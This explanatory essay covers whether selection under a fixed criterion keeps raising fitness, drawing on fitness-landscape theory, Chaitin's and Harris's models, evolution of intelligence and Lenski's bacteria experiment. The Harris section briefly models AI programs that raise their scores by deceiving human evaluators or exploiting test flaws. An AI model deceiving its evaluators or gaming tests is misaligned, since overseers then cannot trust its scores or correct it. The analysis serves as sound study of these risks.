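Such a long climb produces little novelty. The six-step walk turns the first two digits from 0 to 1 and back. In the 20-digit version, each digit changes about a hundred times on average. In 2013 Kaznatcheev suggested that unreachable peaks could explain why biological complexity seems to keep growing, but this construction doesn't support that idea, because the genome stays the same length and ends up almost where it began.

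Strimbu simulated the 20-digit landscape with 200 organisms and compared it with a smooth one, where fitness was the number of 1s. On the smooth landscape, average fitness reached the maximum after about 750 rounds. On the hard landscape, the average over ten runs was still below the maximum after 3,000 rounds. In a typical run, the population started two digits away from the peak and moved to an average of eight digits away, and the first organism reached the peak after about 2,900 rounds. Yet average fitness had reached roughly 90% of the maximum by round 1,000, so the slow improvement after that can look much like a plateau.

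The result also depends on how the population chooses its steps. On the four-digit table, a population that moves to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour needs 4.7 steps on average instead of six. Kaznatcheev therefore looked for landscapes where random choice is also slow, and found them in work by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó on an algorithm for linear programming. For large *n*, a random uphill walk on these landscapes almost always takes at least *e*<sup>c∛n</sup> steps, where *c* is a positive constant, even though an uphill path of at most *n* steps exists from every starting point.

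These landscapes have a single peak because they lack *reciprocal sign epistasis*, in which each of two mutations determines whether the other raises or lowers the score. The 4-bit trap does have it, as the string 0011 shows. This string scores 1, and changing either 0 to 1 lowers the score to 0, but changing both raises it to 4.

Where reciprocal sign epistasis is present, there may be no short uphill path to a peak. In the *NK model*, each of *N* genes contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own form and the forms of *K* other genes. Kaznatcheev proved that with *K* = 2 or more, some NK landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. He also proved that, if some local search problems have no efficient solution, no process that a computer could simulate efficiently can quickly find a local peak on every NK landscape. This includes evolution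 with sex, drift or large populations. The assumption is unproven, but most computer scientists accept it. According to *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026), finding peaks is intractable under the same assumption even when genes interact only in pairs.

These results all concern the worst case, so they prove that hard landscapes exist but not that organisms or computer programs usually evolve on them. Kaznatcheev chose the worst case because he saw no empirical basis for deciding what a typical landscape looks like. In the survey he relied on, the largest landscape with every combination measured had six genes, far too few to show how the climb to a peak lengthens as the number of genes grows. He pointed to the bacteria that were still improving after 50,000 generations, but conceded that they might have been moving from one easily found peak to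 another.

*When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a large class of fitness landscapes that are easy for most kinds of search. In these landscapes, the genes can be ordered so that each one has a single best form that depends only on the genes before it. A population that moves to any fitter neighbour at random reaches the peak quickly on all of these landscapes, but one that always takes the biggest available gain can need exponentially many steps on some of them.

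A landscape hard enough to keep a population climbing for a very long time may also keep it from ever finding the ability we care about. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) shows that, on many landscapes, the time a population takes to find sequences that encode a new biological function grows exponentially with sequence length, even if a broad slope leads towards the target.

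### Chaitin's number-naming programs

With a fixed number of genes, there is always a highest score. In *Proving Darwin* (2012), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin presents a model without this limit. His organism is a computer program that outputs one whole number and stops, and its fitness is the size of that number. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and returns a new one. A mutation *k* bits long has a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>. If the new organism outputs a larger number, it replaces the old one.

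An organism whose goal is to name a larger number could improve forever by adding 1, but that would be no more interesting than the counter in the previous section. Faster progress needs better methods, such as multiplication and then repeated powers. No fixed method is enough, as shown by the *Busy Beaver* function BB(*N*), the largest number that any program of at most *N* bits can output. A program can be made to output its own running time, so if a computable formula always exceeded BB, we could use it to calculate how long to wait before concluding that a program will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program will stop. BB therefore outgrows every computable formula, and there will always be harder tasks for an organism with this goal.

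Chaitin compares three ways of reaching BB(*N*), ignoring constant factors. Guessing a whole new organism each time takes about 2<sup>N</sup> tries. Choosing the best mutation every time takes about *N*. Random mutations whose gains accumulate take between *N*² and *N*³. For *N* = 100, these come to about 10<sup>30</sup>, 100, and between 10,000 and a million tries.

His proof uses Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits will eventually stop. The organism carries an estimate of Ω that is too low. It runs all possible programs side by side until the combined probability of those that have stopped reaches that estimate, then outputs a number at least as large as the time this took. A better estimate takes longer to reach and so produces a larger number.

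A useful mutation adds 1/2<sup>k</sup> to the estimate. If Ω begins 0.1011 in binary, adding 1/2 works, adding a further 1/4 overshoots, and adding 1/8 and then 1/16 instead works. Specifying *k* takes about log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so the mutation for a given *k* turns up roughly once in *k* tries. Working through *k* = 1, 2, …, *N* therefore takes about 1 + 2 + … + *N* tries, or roughly *N*²/2, apart from factors that grow more slowly.

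The main objection concerns proposed organisms whose estimates are too high. Such an organism runs forever because the total never reaches its estimate. Something has to reject it, but Turing's result means that no program can identify every such case. Chaitin therefore assumes an *oracle*, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a program will stop.

Besides removing failures, the oracle gives the organism one digit of Ω each time it accepts or rejects a proposal. The first *N* digits would, in principle, be enough to work out whether any program of up to *N* bits stops. One short program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, stopping only if it finds one, so enough digits of Ω would settle Goldbach's conjecture. The organism therefore accumulates information about problems that nobody set it, but that information comes from the oracle.

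A real system would need a time limit instead. A program that must finish within *T* steps can write at most *T* digits and read at most *T* bits of its own code. The score then has a maximum again, and only finitely many programs differ in ways that affect it. Extending the limit would raise the maximum, but the available computing time would then determine how high the score could get.

### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

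Chaitin's mutations are random, whereas an AI that writes its own successor could make large, directed changes. Harris models this process as an infinite tree in which each program is a node with branches to the successors it might design. The probability of each successor depends only on the program itself, and no branch leads back to an earlier design. Humans use a fixed rule, which could be an objective test or a person's judgement, to decide how much computing each program's successors receive. This amount is the program's fitness.

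Fitness need not rise under these assumptions. In Harris's example, each program designs exactly one successor, so the tree has no branches. The successors have no competitors, so their fitness can fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on towards zero.

When a program has competitors, its long-run success depends on its descendants. Let *Z*(*s*) be the total amount of descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit of the program. The *lineage exponent* is the limit of *Z*(*s*)<sup>1/s</sup> as *s* grows, which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation.

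Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is larger than B's by 3 to 1. After three generations it is smaller, by 3 to 4, and after ten, by 3 to 512. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. In this model, a lineage can overcome a temporary disadvantage, such as that of a stepping stone to a better design. But the model treats the amount of each program as continuous, so a lineage can become rare without disappearing, whereas a developer who kept only the best program after the first generation would have discarded B.

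A lineage exponent can't rise from parent to descendant, because a descendant's own descendants are also descendants of its ancestors. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. Fitness changes by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. A line that always improves approaches a fitness of 2, but a line whose first step is downward can never exceed 1. The population gradually loses every line that has ever taken a downward step.

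To guarantee rising fitness, Harris needs a way to preserve gains, so he first assumes that every program has at least a probability η (eta) of designing a successor no worse than itself. This *η-preservation* prevents a lasting collapse but still allows mean fitness to rise and fall forever. With η = 1/2 and a particular set of side branches, his formulas give a mean fitness that alternates between about 0.63 and 0.40, although the best programs always have a fitness of 1.

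The stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires every program to produce a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. For example, if η = 0.1, a program with a fitness of 1 could produce a locked copy a tenth of the time and otherwise design a successor with a fitness of 2. A tenth of that successor's offspring are also locked copies, and the rest have a fitness of 0.

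| Generation | Amount with fitness 0 | Fitness 1 | Fitness 2 | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 46.08 | 2.00 |

The locked copies survive the collapse in generation 2 and then multiply. Harris proves that if η-locking holds and fitness has an upper bound, mean fitness always converges to the highest reachable level, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. Which levels are reachable depends on the designs that the first program and its descendants actually produce, so the highest one may be far below what a different starting program could achieve.

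The same theorem implies that locked copies, which can't invent anything, eventually make up almost the entire population. The remaining programs may still find better designs. Harris gives an example in which their fitness keeps rising forever, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, but by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches 1.

If fitness has no upper bound, η-locking guarantees only that mean fitness will keep reaching new highs. Each new design might be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring make up nearly the whole population. If 10% of those offspring are locked copies, 10% have the next, fitter design and 80% are failures, then nearly 80% of the population can have zero fitness while the mean grows without limit. Harris leaves open whether the mean can also repeatedly fall back to low levels.

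He then considers a score with two parts, one earned by real capability and one by deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that the two parts are added together, that they evolve independently, and that η-locking and an upper bound hold. If capability can contribute up to 6 points and deception up to 4, the highest total is 10, and only a program with the maximum of both can reach it. Selection therefore drives both to their maximum. Independence matters because if each point gained through deception meant a point lost from capability, every mixture would earn the same total and selection would not favour one over another.

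Harris tentatively concludes that objective tests may be safer than human judgement because they don't reward programs for deceiving human evaluators, though he acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. He also shows that if average usefulness is a continuous function of fitness, the population's expected usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness, which may be low.

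The model leaves out much of what real AI systems might do. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, or respond to one another or to human behaviour. They can't merge their code, reuse parts of older designs, or change how they design successors based on the current state of the population.

### Conditions for lasting gains

A score can keep rising under a fixed criterion if there is room above the current score and a supply of variants that score higher. There is room if the score has no ceiling, as in Chaitin's model, or if the peak takes too long to reach, as on a hard landscape. A score with a ceiling can still rise forever, but the gains must eventually become tiny. The population also has to keep its gains without filling up with copies that no longer change, and the evaluator has to detect better variants when they appear.

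None of these theorems is about general capability. The proofs would still hold if we gave every genotype a second number, chosen however we liked, for its performance on some other task. In Kaznatcheev's four-digit landscape, for example, performance on the other task could fall at each of the six steps that raise the score.

By the Price equation, selection raises the average of an untested ability when that ability covaries positively with fitness. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 2 and the other half a fitness of 1, and offspring are exact copies. If the fitter half scores 5 on another task and the rest score 3, the covariance between fitness and score is 0.5, and one round of selection raises the average score from 4 to 4.33. If the two scores are reversed, the average falls to 3.67. Once the fitter type has taken over, the covariance is zero, and selection has no further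 effect on the other task until new variants arise. Whether selection on one criterion builds untested abilities therefore depends on which variants arise and whether the fitter ones also tend to do better on other tasks.

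## What the history of life can and cannot show

The history of life is a record of which variants did arise, and it includes at least one general capability. Humans can prove theorems and fly aircraft, although none of their distant ancestors left more children by doing either. This suggests a simple argument:

1. Natural selection applies one simple criterion, reproduction, which has never changed.
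2. Selection under this criterion produced eyes, flight and human intelligence.
3. Therefore a simple, fixed criterion can yield general capability.

Some writers extend the argument to machines. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Hans Moravec, who compared evolved intelligence to the flight of birds, bats and insects, which showed that flight was possible before humans managed it. They distinguish one version of the argument, in which the success of blind evolution shows that the problem can't be too hard for engineers, from another, in which engineers produce intelligence by running evolution on fast computers. Both versions depend on the assumption that if evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.

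### Reproduction sets a moving task

The first premise holds only for the criterion, which is reproduction. The task, meaning what an organism must do to reproduce, changes with the climate, with other organisms, and with how earlier organisms altered the place where it lives.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen made the best-known case for the importance of other organisms. In 1973 he used the geological lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long intervals, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. For example, if 10% of the genera in a group die out every million years, 1,000 genera fall to 900 after one million years, 810 after two and 349 after ten. If genera got steadily better at surviving, the share lost every million years would fall below 10% as the survivors aged.

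Van Valen's explanation was the *Red Queen hypothesis*, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) explains that species coevolve within ecological networks. A species can therefore improve for millions of years without becoming less likely to go extinct. But the fossil pattern doesn't prove that coevolution is the cause, because extinction rates would also be constant if species died out through accidents that were equally likely to strike old and new ones.

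In an *arms race*, two lineages keep raising the standard for each other. Faster foxes favour faster hares, which in turn favour faster foxes. This can go on for a long time without producing anything except speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite the races between immune systems and parasites as one way selection power goes to traits unrelated to intelligence.

Organisms also change the tasks of later organisms by altering their surroundings, which biologists call *niche construction*. Beavers build dams, and their descendants then live in ponds. Early microbes released oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before the atmosphere held enough for oxygen-breathing life. That way of living became possible without any change to the criterion.

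The biologist Conrad Waddington suggested that rising complexity reinforces itself, because more species make for more complex niches, which more complex organisms then fill. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, lists this among several explanations for the rise and finds that none has solid empirical support.

The history of life is therefore poor evidence about evolution toward a fixed goal. We also can't use it to measure how much the changing goal contributed to new capabilities, because we have no second Earth where the goal stayed the same. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments with digital organisms and with programs that play against themselves.

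### Passive and driven trends

The second premise is true, but it doesn't show that selection generally pushes organisms towards greater ability, as people often assume. Nobody has measured ability across the fossil record. Biologists have instead mostly studied complexity, which McShea defines as the number of kinds of parts, or of interactions among them. His definition deliberately ignores function, so a wrecked car can be as complex as a working one. A rise in complexity is therefore at best indirect evidence of new capabilities.

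The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that maximum complexity would rise even if selection had no general preference for it. In a 1994 article in Scientific American, he wrote that life began next to a "left wall", the simplest form that chemistry and physics allow. Lineages could move away from this wall only by becoming more complex. Many later became simpler, but they moved into a range of complexity that other organisms already occupied. McShea calls this a *passive* trend, as opposed to a *driven* trend, in which increases outnumber decreases within lineages.

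A small model shows the difference. Start 1,024 lineages at level 1, the minimum. At each step, every lineage moves up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 1 stays there when it would have moved down. In the passive version, both directions are equally likely. In the driven version, a lineage moves up three times in four. These are the expected results after ten steps:

| | Passive | Driven |
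|---|---|---|
| Lineages at level 1 | 252 | 19 |
| Most common level | 1 | 7 |
| Mean level | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Lineages at level 11, the highest possible | 1 | 58 |

Mean and maximum complexity rise in both kinds of trend, so the existence of humans or whales can't show which kind occurred. The most common level of complexity differs between the two, and by that measure life as a whole looks passive. Gould (2001) notes in *The Pattern of Life's History* that life consisted only of single-celled creatures for five-sixths of its history, and he argues that the most common level of complexity has never changed.

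That doesn't exclude driven trends within particular groups. One test for a driven trend is whether the group's minimum rises too, since a passive trend should leave some lineages near the wall. Another test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts increases and decreases. This second test has to use lineages far from the wall, because those next to it can only go up.

The strongest evidence for a driven trend comes from crustaceans. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured complexity by how much an animal's limbs differ from one another. They paired extinct groups from the Paleozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, with related groups that include living species. The more recent group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the index. If increases and decreases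 were equally likely, 10 or more increases would occur only about 2% of the time. In a statement reproduced in Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, Adamowicz cautioned that the trend does not describe all of life, since bacteria are very simple and among the most successful organisms.

Elsewhere the evidence conflicts, even for the backbone alone. McShea found no bias towards greater complexity in vertebrate backbones, which suggests a passive trend. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* also attributes the trend in mammals mainly to passive processes. But *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* reports a few separate shifts in the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, rather than a random walk or a long-term driven trend. McShea recommended "an emphatic agnosticism" after reviewing the evidence on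 animals in 1996.

The average size in a group can also rise quickly when larger-bodied lineages diversify more than others, even without a matching trend within each lineage. *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015) covers the body sizes of 17,208 genera over 542 million years. Mean volume grew 150-fold and maximum volume more than 100,000-fold, which is more than drift from a small starting size can explain. Most of the increase came from some classes of animals diversifying more than others, rather than from widespread selection for larger bodies within populations.

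Selection favours greater intelligence only where it helps reproduction more than it hinders it, so there is good reason to expect no general selection pressure towards intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence can require more energy or delay maturity, and that an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning.

A passive trend could still produce a few highly complex lineages if many lineages run in parallel. In the passive version of the model, lineages average about level 3, while the highest of the 1,024 usually reaches level 10 or 11. A single lineage run under a similar rule is likely to end up closer to the average than to the highest.

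### Observers always find a success

Shulman and Bostrom explain why the evolution of human intelligence on Earth, the one planet we have been able to examine closely, doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because nobody exists to observe the failures.

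How much we can still learn depends on an unsettled question in probability. Imagine that somebody tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Two principles give different answers about the coin:

- The *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) treats you as a random member of the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads, but had only a 1% chance of it after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely.
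- The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you see your room number. The number then cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

SIA strongly favours easy intelligence, because there would then be about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us as in the hard case. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, that evidence would make almost no difference. But the same reasoning makes us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we start by giving that idea any positive probability. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such strong empirical conclusions from almost no evidence.

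Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the existence of human intelligence isn't evidence about whether such intelligence evolves often or rarely, because all observers with human-level intelligence would find that it had evolved. The same applies to every step that their evolution required, possibly including the origin of life and of nervous systems. Traits outside our own ancestry are more informative. We could have existed without bats, so if we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it in bats would make the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

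### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for intelligence that evolved separately from ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

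These cases count against the idea that complex learning is nearly impossible to evolve from a simple nervous system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes them as unbiased evidence. They are unbiased in that our existence didn't require them, but they aren't fully independent of our own case, because all of these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor we did. Nervous systems may have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

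Eyes, a standard example in the second premise, have a similar problem. They developed in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes, including PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of that ancestor could likewise have made later intelligence possible.

We can also learn little from these cases about the gap in intelligence between crows and humans. Only the human lineage is known to have crossed it. That may be because crossing it is very hard, or because the first species to do so takes over the niche for tool users and prevents others from following. The brains of octopuses and crows might also work in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't easily be adapted to other tasks.

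### Timing and computing cost

The timing of our evolution is another clue. A step is *hard* if it would take longer, on average, than the period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing one hard step by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*, and the chance of completing *n* of them in sequence is proportional to *t*<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion. If intelligence requires n hard steps, then among planets where it appears within 5.5 billion years, the share where it appears within 4.4 billion is (4.4/5.5)<sup>n</sup> = 0.8<sup>n</sup>. With seven hard steps, the share is 21%, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. With 20 it is about 1%, and with 100 about two in ten billion. Our history therefore probably didn't include hundreds of hard steps.

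But this doesn't put an upper limit on how hard each step was. Hanson imagines people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and considers only those who succeed. Even if one lock takes a million years to open on average, they will have opened it in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours. A step with minuscule odds would therefore look the same in our history as one that was only moderately hard.

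The physicist Brandon Carter thought the timing of our evolution suggests that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. It would be a coincidence if the typical time needed matched the lifetime of a star, so Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve. His argument assumes that we start with almost no idea of how long evolution should take.

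The computing power needed to repeat the process is just as uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons exist in animals at any one time. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, a computer would have to simulate 10<sup>34</sup> neurons at once. At 1,000 operations per second for a very simple model of a neuron, that is 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models, they give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, although the inputs they list give a low end of about 10<sup>34</sup>.

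Engineers could avoid much of this work by selecting directly for intelligence and testing candidates in simple environments. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all we know, this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But their estimate of the computation needed to simulate evolution leaves out bodies and surroundings. They also assume that one planet is enough. If intelligence usually fails to evolve, a reliable repeat would need many simulated planets and proportionally more computation.

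Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection effects do not seriously undermine the evolutionary argument, because SIA strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily and the evidence under SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. That is a reasonable conclusion about whether intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. Natural history shows that selection for reproduction can produce general capability on a planet full of organisms that keep changing one another's tasks. But with only one success to go on, we can't usefully estimate how often that happens or what it would take to repeat.

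## Bacteria in a constant environment: does fitness keep rising?

Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) has kept bacteria in nearly constant conditions for tens of thousands of generations, so it is a good place to see whether organisms in a constant environment eventually run out of ways to improve. Many biologists expected that they would. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) described a fitness plateau in a constant environment as the most consistent result of more than two decades of experimental evolution.

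### The flasks and the freezer

Each of the twelve populations lives in 10 ml of liquid at 37°C. The cells go through about 6.6 generations, or doublings, a day to make up for each daily transfer. Lenski and colleagues explain that the low concentration of glucose keeps the cells sparse and their waste products scarce, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the opportunities for cells to affect one another.

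Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the team freezes samples of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants from any stage of the experiment. The team can also restart a contaminated population from an earlier sample. According to Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*, such restarts had left one population 2,500 generations behind the others and another 500 behind.

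According to the LTEE website, the team has also frozen samples from generation 82,500 since the experiment returned to Michigan State University. The Barrick Lab was "pretty sure" that fitness had reached an all-time high at generation 80,000, but left it to future experiments to determine which population was fittest. The detailed measurements described below stop at generation 60,000.

### Two curves with different futures

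Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two formulas to 50,000 generations of data from competitions against the ancestor. If *w* is relative fitness and *t* is the number of generations, the formulas are:

- *Hyperbolic*: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)
- *Power law*: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)<sup>0.0950</sup>

In the hyperbolic formula, *t*/(*t* + 4431) equals one half at generation 4,431 and then slowly approaches 1, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007. Under the power law, fitness has no upper limit but rises more and more slowly. After the first few thousand generations, each doubling of the elapsed time raises it by only about 7%.

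| Generation | Hyperbolic | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two curves nearly coincide for the first 20,000 generations and differ greatly only beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today. A million generations would take about 410 years of daily transfers.

Lenski and colleagues point out that even millions of generations ahead, the power law predicts growth rates that some bacterial species can reach under ideal conditions. But the predicted fitness rises without limit, reaching 10 after about 2.7 billion years of transfers. Cells can't divide infinitely fast, so the power law must eventually fail.

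Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski also fitted each formula to only the early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, and tested how well it predicted the rest. The hyperbolic formula consistently underestimated the later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately.

### More than 1,100 competitions

Lenski and colleagues (2015) extended this test to generations that nobody had measured when the formulas were fitted. The hyperbolic formula predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. To detect such a small difference, the researchers replaced the ancestor with a much fitter competitor from one of the populations at generation 40,000. Because the competitors were closely matched, the competitions could run for three days, which made the results more precise.

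The team tested nine populations at three time points, with about 40 competitions for each of the 27 samples. Twenty coauthors ran 27 competitions each, and Wiser ran the other 594.

| Generations | Hyperbolic prediction | Power-law prediction | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

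The hyperbolic prediction was clearly too low. The power law's prediction was much closer but still somewhat low. If the power law were correct, a discrepancy this large would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The gains showed no sign of slowing between the two intervals, although the expected slowdown was too small to detect reliably.

These comparisons assume that a gain against the evolved opponent would also be a gain against the ancestor. That assumption failed in Paquin and Adams's yeast experiment, but it seems to hold here. An earlier study ran hundreds of competitions among samples from one LTEE population without finding a significant exception. Lenski and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the fitness measured at generation 60,000 and the fitness predicted from competitions against the ancestor.

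Individual populations improved less steadily than the average suggests. Population Ara+4 gained only about 0.9% in fitness in the first 10,000 generations of the test, too little to distinguish from no gain, and then 5.2% in the next 10,000. A long period without measurable gain therefore doesn't prove that a population has reached a fitness peak.

Ara+1 is a better candidate for a population whose fitness has stopped rising. It was the least fit of the nine at all three time points, and its gain fell from about 2.3% to 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also has unusually many mutations caused by *insertion sequences*, short pieces of DNA that can insert themselves into genes and often disable them. Lenski and colleagues suggest that these mutations brought early gains but left fewer opportunities for later refinement.

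*Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* gives some support to that idea. In the first 4,000 generations, samples with more insertion-sequence mutations tended to have higher fitness, but from generation 5,000 onwards they tended to have lower fitness. This correlation doesn't prove that the insertions limited Ara+1's fitness.

The team left out three populations. Two, Ara−2 and Ara+6, no longer form colonies that researchers can count reliably. The third, Ara−3, evolved to feed on citrate, and its success depends so strongly on how many cells of each type are present that the usual competition experiment can't measure it. The result therefore covers three quarters of the populations and leaves out the one with the most striking new ability. The other two exclusions could bias the average in either direction.

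### Why the gains get smaller

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived a power law from a model with two main ingredients, *clonal interference* and *diminishing returns*.

Clonal interference is competition between beneficial mutations spreading at the same time. The bacteria in the LTEE reproduce without sex, so two mutations in different cells can't combine. Suppose one cell in a population of 30 million acquires mutation A, which raises its relative fitness to 1.05. Chance eliminates most new mutants, but this one survives. Its lineage gains 0.05 doublings per generation on the ancestor, so after 400 generations it has about 2<sup>20</sup> descendants, or one million.

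At generation 200, a cell without mutation A acquires mutation B, which raises its fitness to 1.10. By generation 400, this cell also has about a million descendants, and its lineage then outgrows A's. By generation 500, about 94% of the population carries B and about 3% carries A. A's lineage will probably die out, even though A made cells fitter than the ancestor.

Diminishing returns means that the same mutation tends to help less in a fitter cell. In *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, Reddy and Desai (2021) show that this pattern arises generically in their model when mutations change one another's effects, so it doesn't need a special explanation for each mutation.

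A simplified calculation shows how these effects can produce a power law. Suppose a typical successful mutation gives an advantage of *s* in the ancestor but only *s*/*w*<sup>g</sup> in a cell with fitness *w*, where *g* measures how strongly returns diminish. A large population usually has several beneficial mutants available, so the pace of adaptation depends mainly on how long the winning mutant takes to spread, which is inversely proportional to its advantage. If the advantage halves, each mutation adds half as much fitness and takes twice as long to spread, so fitness rises at a quarter of its former rate.

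The proportional rate of gain is therefore a constant divided by *w*<sup>2g</sup>. Solving this equation gives the power law *w* = (*ct* + 1)<sup>1/(2g)</sup>, where *c* is another constant. The fitted exponent of 0.0950 corresponds to *g* ≈ 5.3.

At generation 60,000, the quantity in brackets is 0.00515 × 60,000 + 1 = 310. Each mutation then adds 1/√310, or about an eighteenth, as much fitness as it would have in the ancestor, so one that would have added 10% adds about 0.6%. Fitness rises at 1/310 of its original proportional rate.

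The full model also predicted that populations with higher mutation rates would improve faster. Three of the nine populations have evolved mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's. They were the three fittest at every time point in the 2015 study, but only by a few per cent.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

A slowing curve doesn't prove that returns diminish in this way. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, point out that progress would also slow if each mutation had a fixed value and the population was using up a limited supply of them. They could barely distinguish between such models from the fitness curve. Each fitness estimate had an error of about 3%, and even in the average of six populations, the changes from one time point to the next were within measurement error.

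They therefore also looked at DNA. By generation 40,000, cells from populations with normal mutation rates had accumulated about 60 mutations. Good and Desai estimated that fewer than 30 of these should have been neutral, so most were probably beneficial. About half of the mutations accumulated after generation 10,000, when fitness was rising much more slowly.

Many models that matched the fitness curve could not match the mutation counts. The data were consistent with a "two-epoch" model, in which returns diminish strongly at first and then stop diminishing. In the second epoch, beneficial mutations keep arising with the same range of effects.

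This greatly affects long-term predictions. If fitness kept rising by 5.1% every 20,000 generations, as it did between generations 40,000 and 60,000, it would reach about 18 by generation 1,000,000, compared with 2.25 under the power law and 1.70 under the hyperbolic formula. A fitness of 18 is hard to believe, but the comparison shows how little we can infer about the next million generations from 60,000 generations of data.

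In 2024 Alejandro Couce and colleagues published a more direct test, *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*. They inserted DNA into genes throughout the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria and measured the effects on fitness. The share of harmful mutations changed little, but beneficial mutations, especially those with large effects, became much rarer. This suggests that large gains become harder to find as the bacteria adapt. However, insertions usually disrupt a gene, so this method could miss subtler improvements.

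Other researchers still expect a plateau. *The rule of declining adaptability in microbial evolution experiments* combines data from several experiments to study how the rate of improvement falls as fitness rises. In its formula, each period's gain in the logarithm of fitness is a fixed fraction of the previous period's. If that fraction were one half, the total gain could never exceed twice the first one. Under the power law, the gains shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, so their total has no limit.

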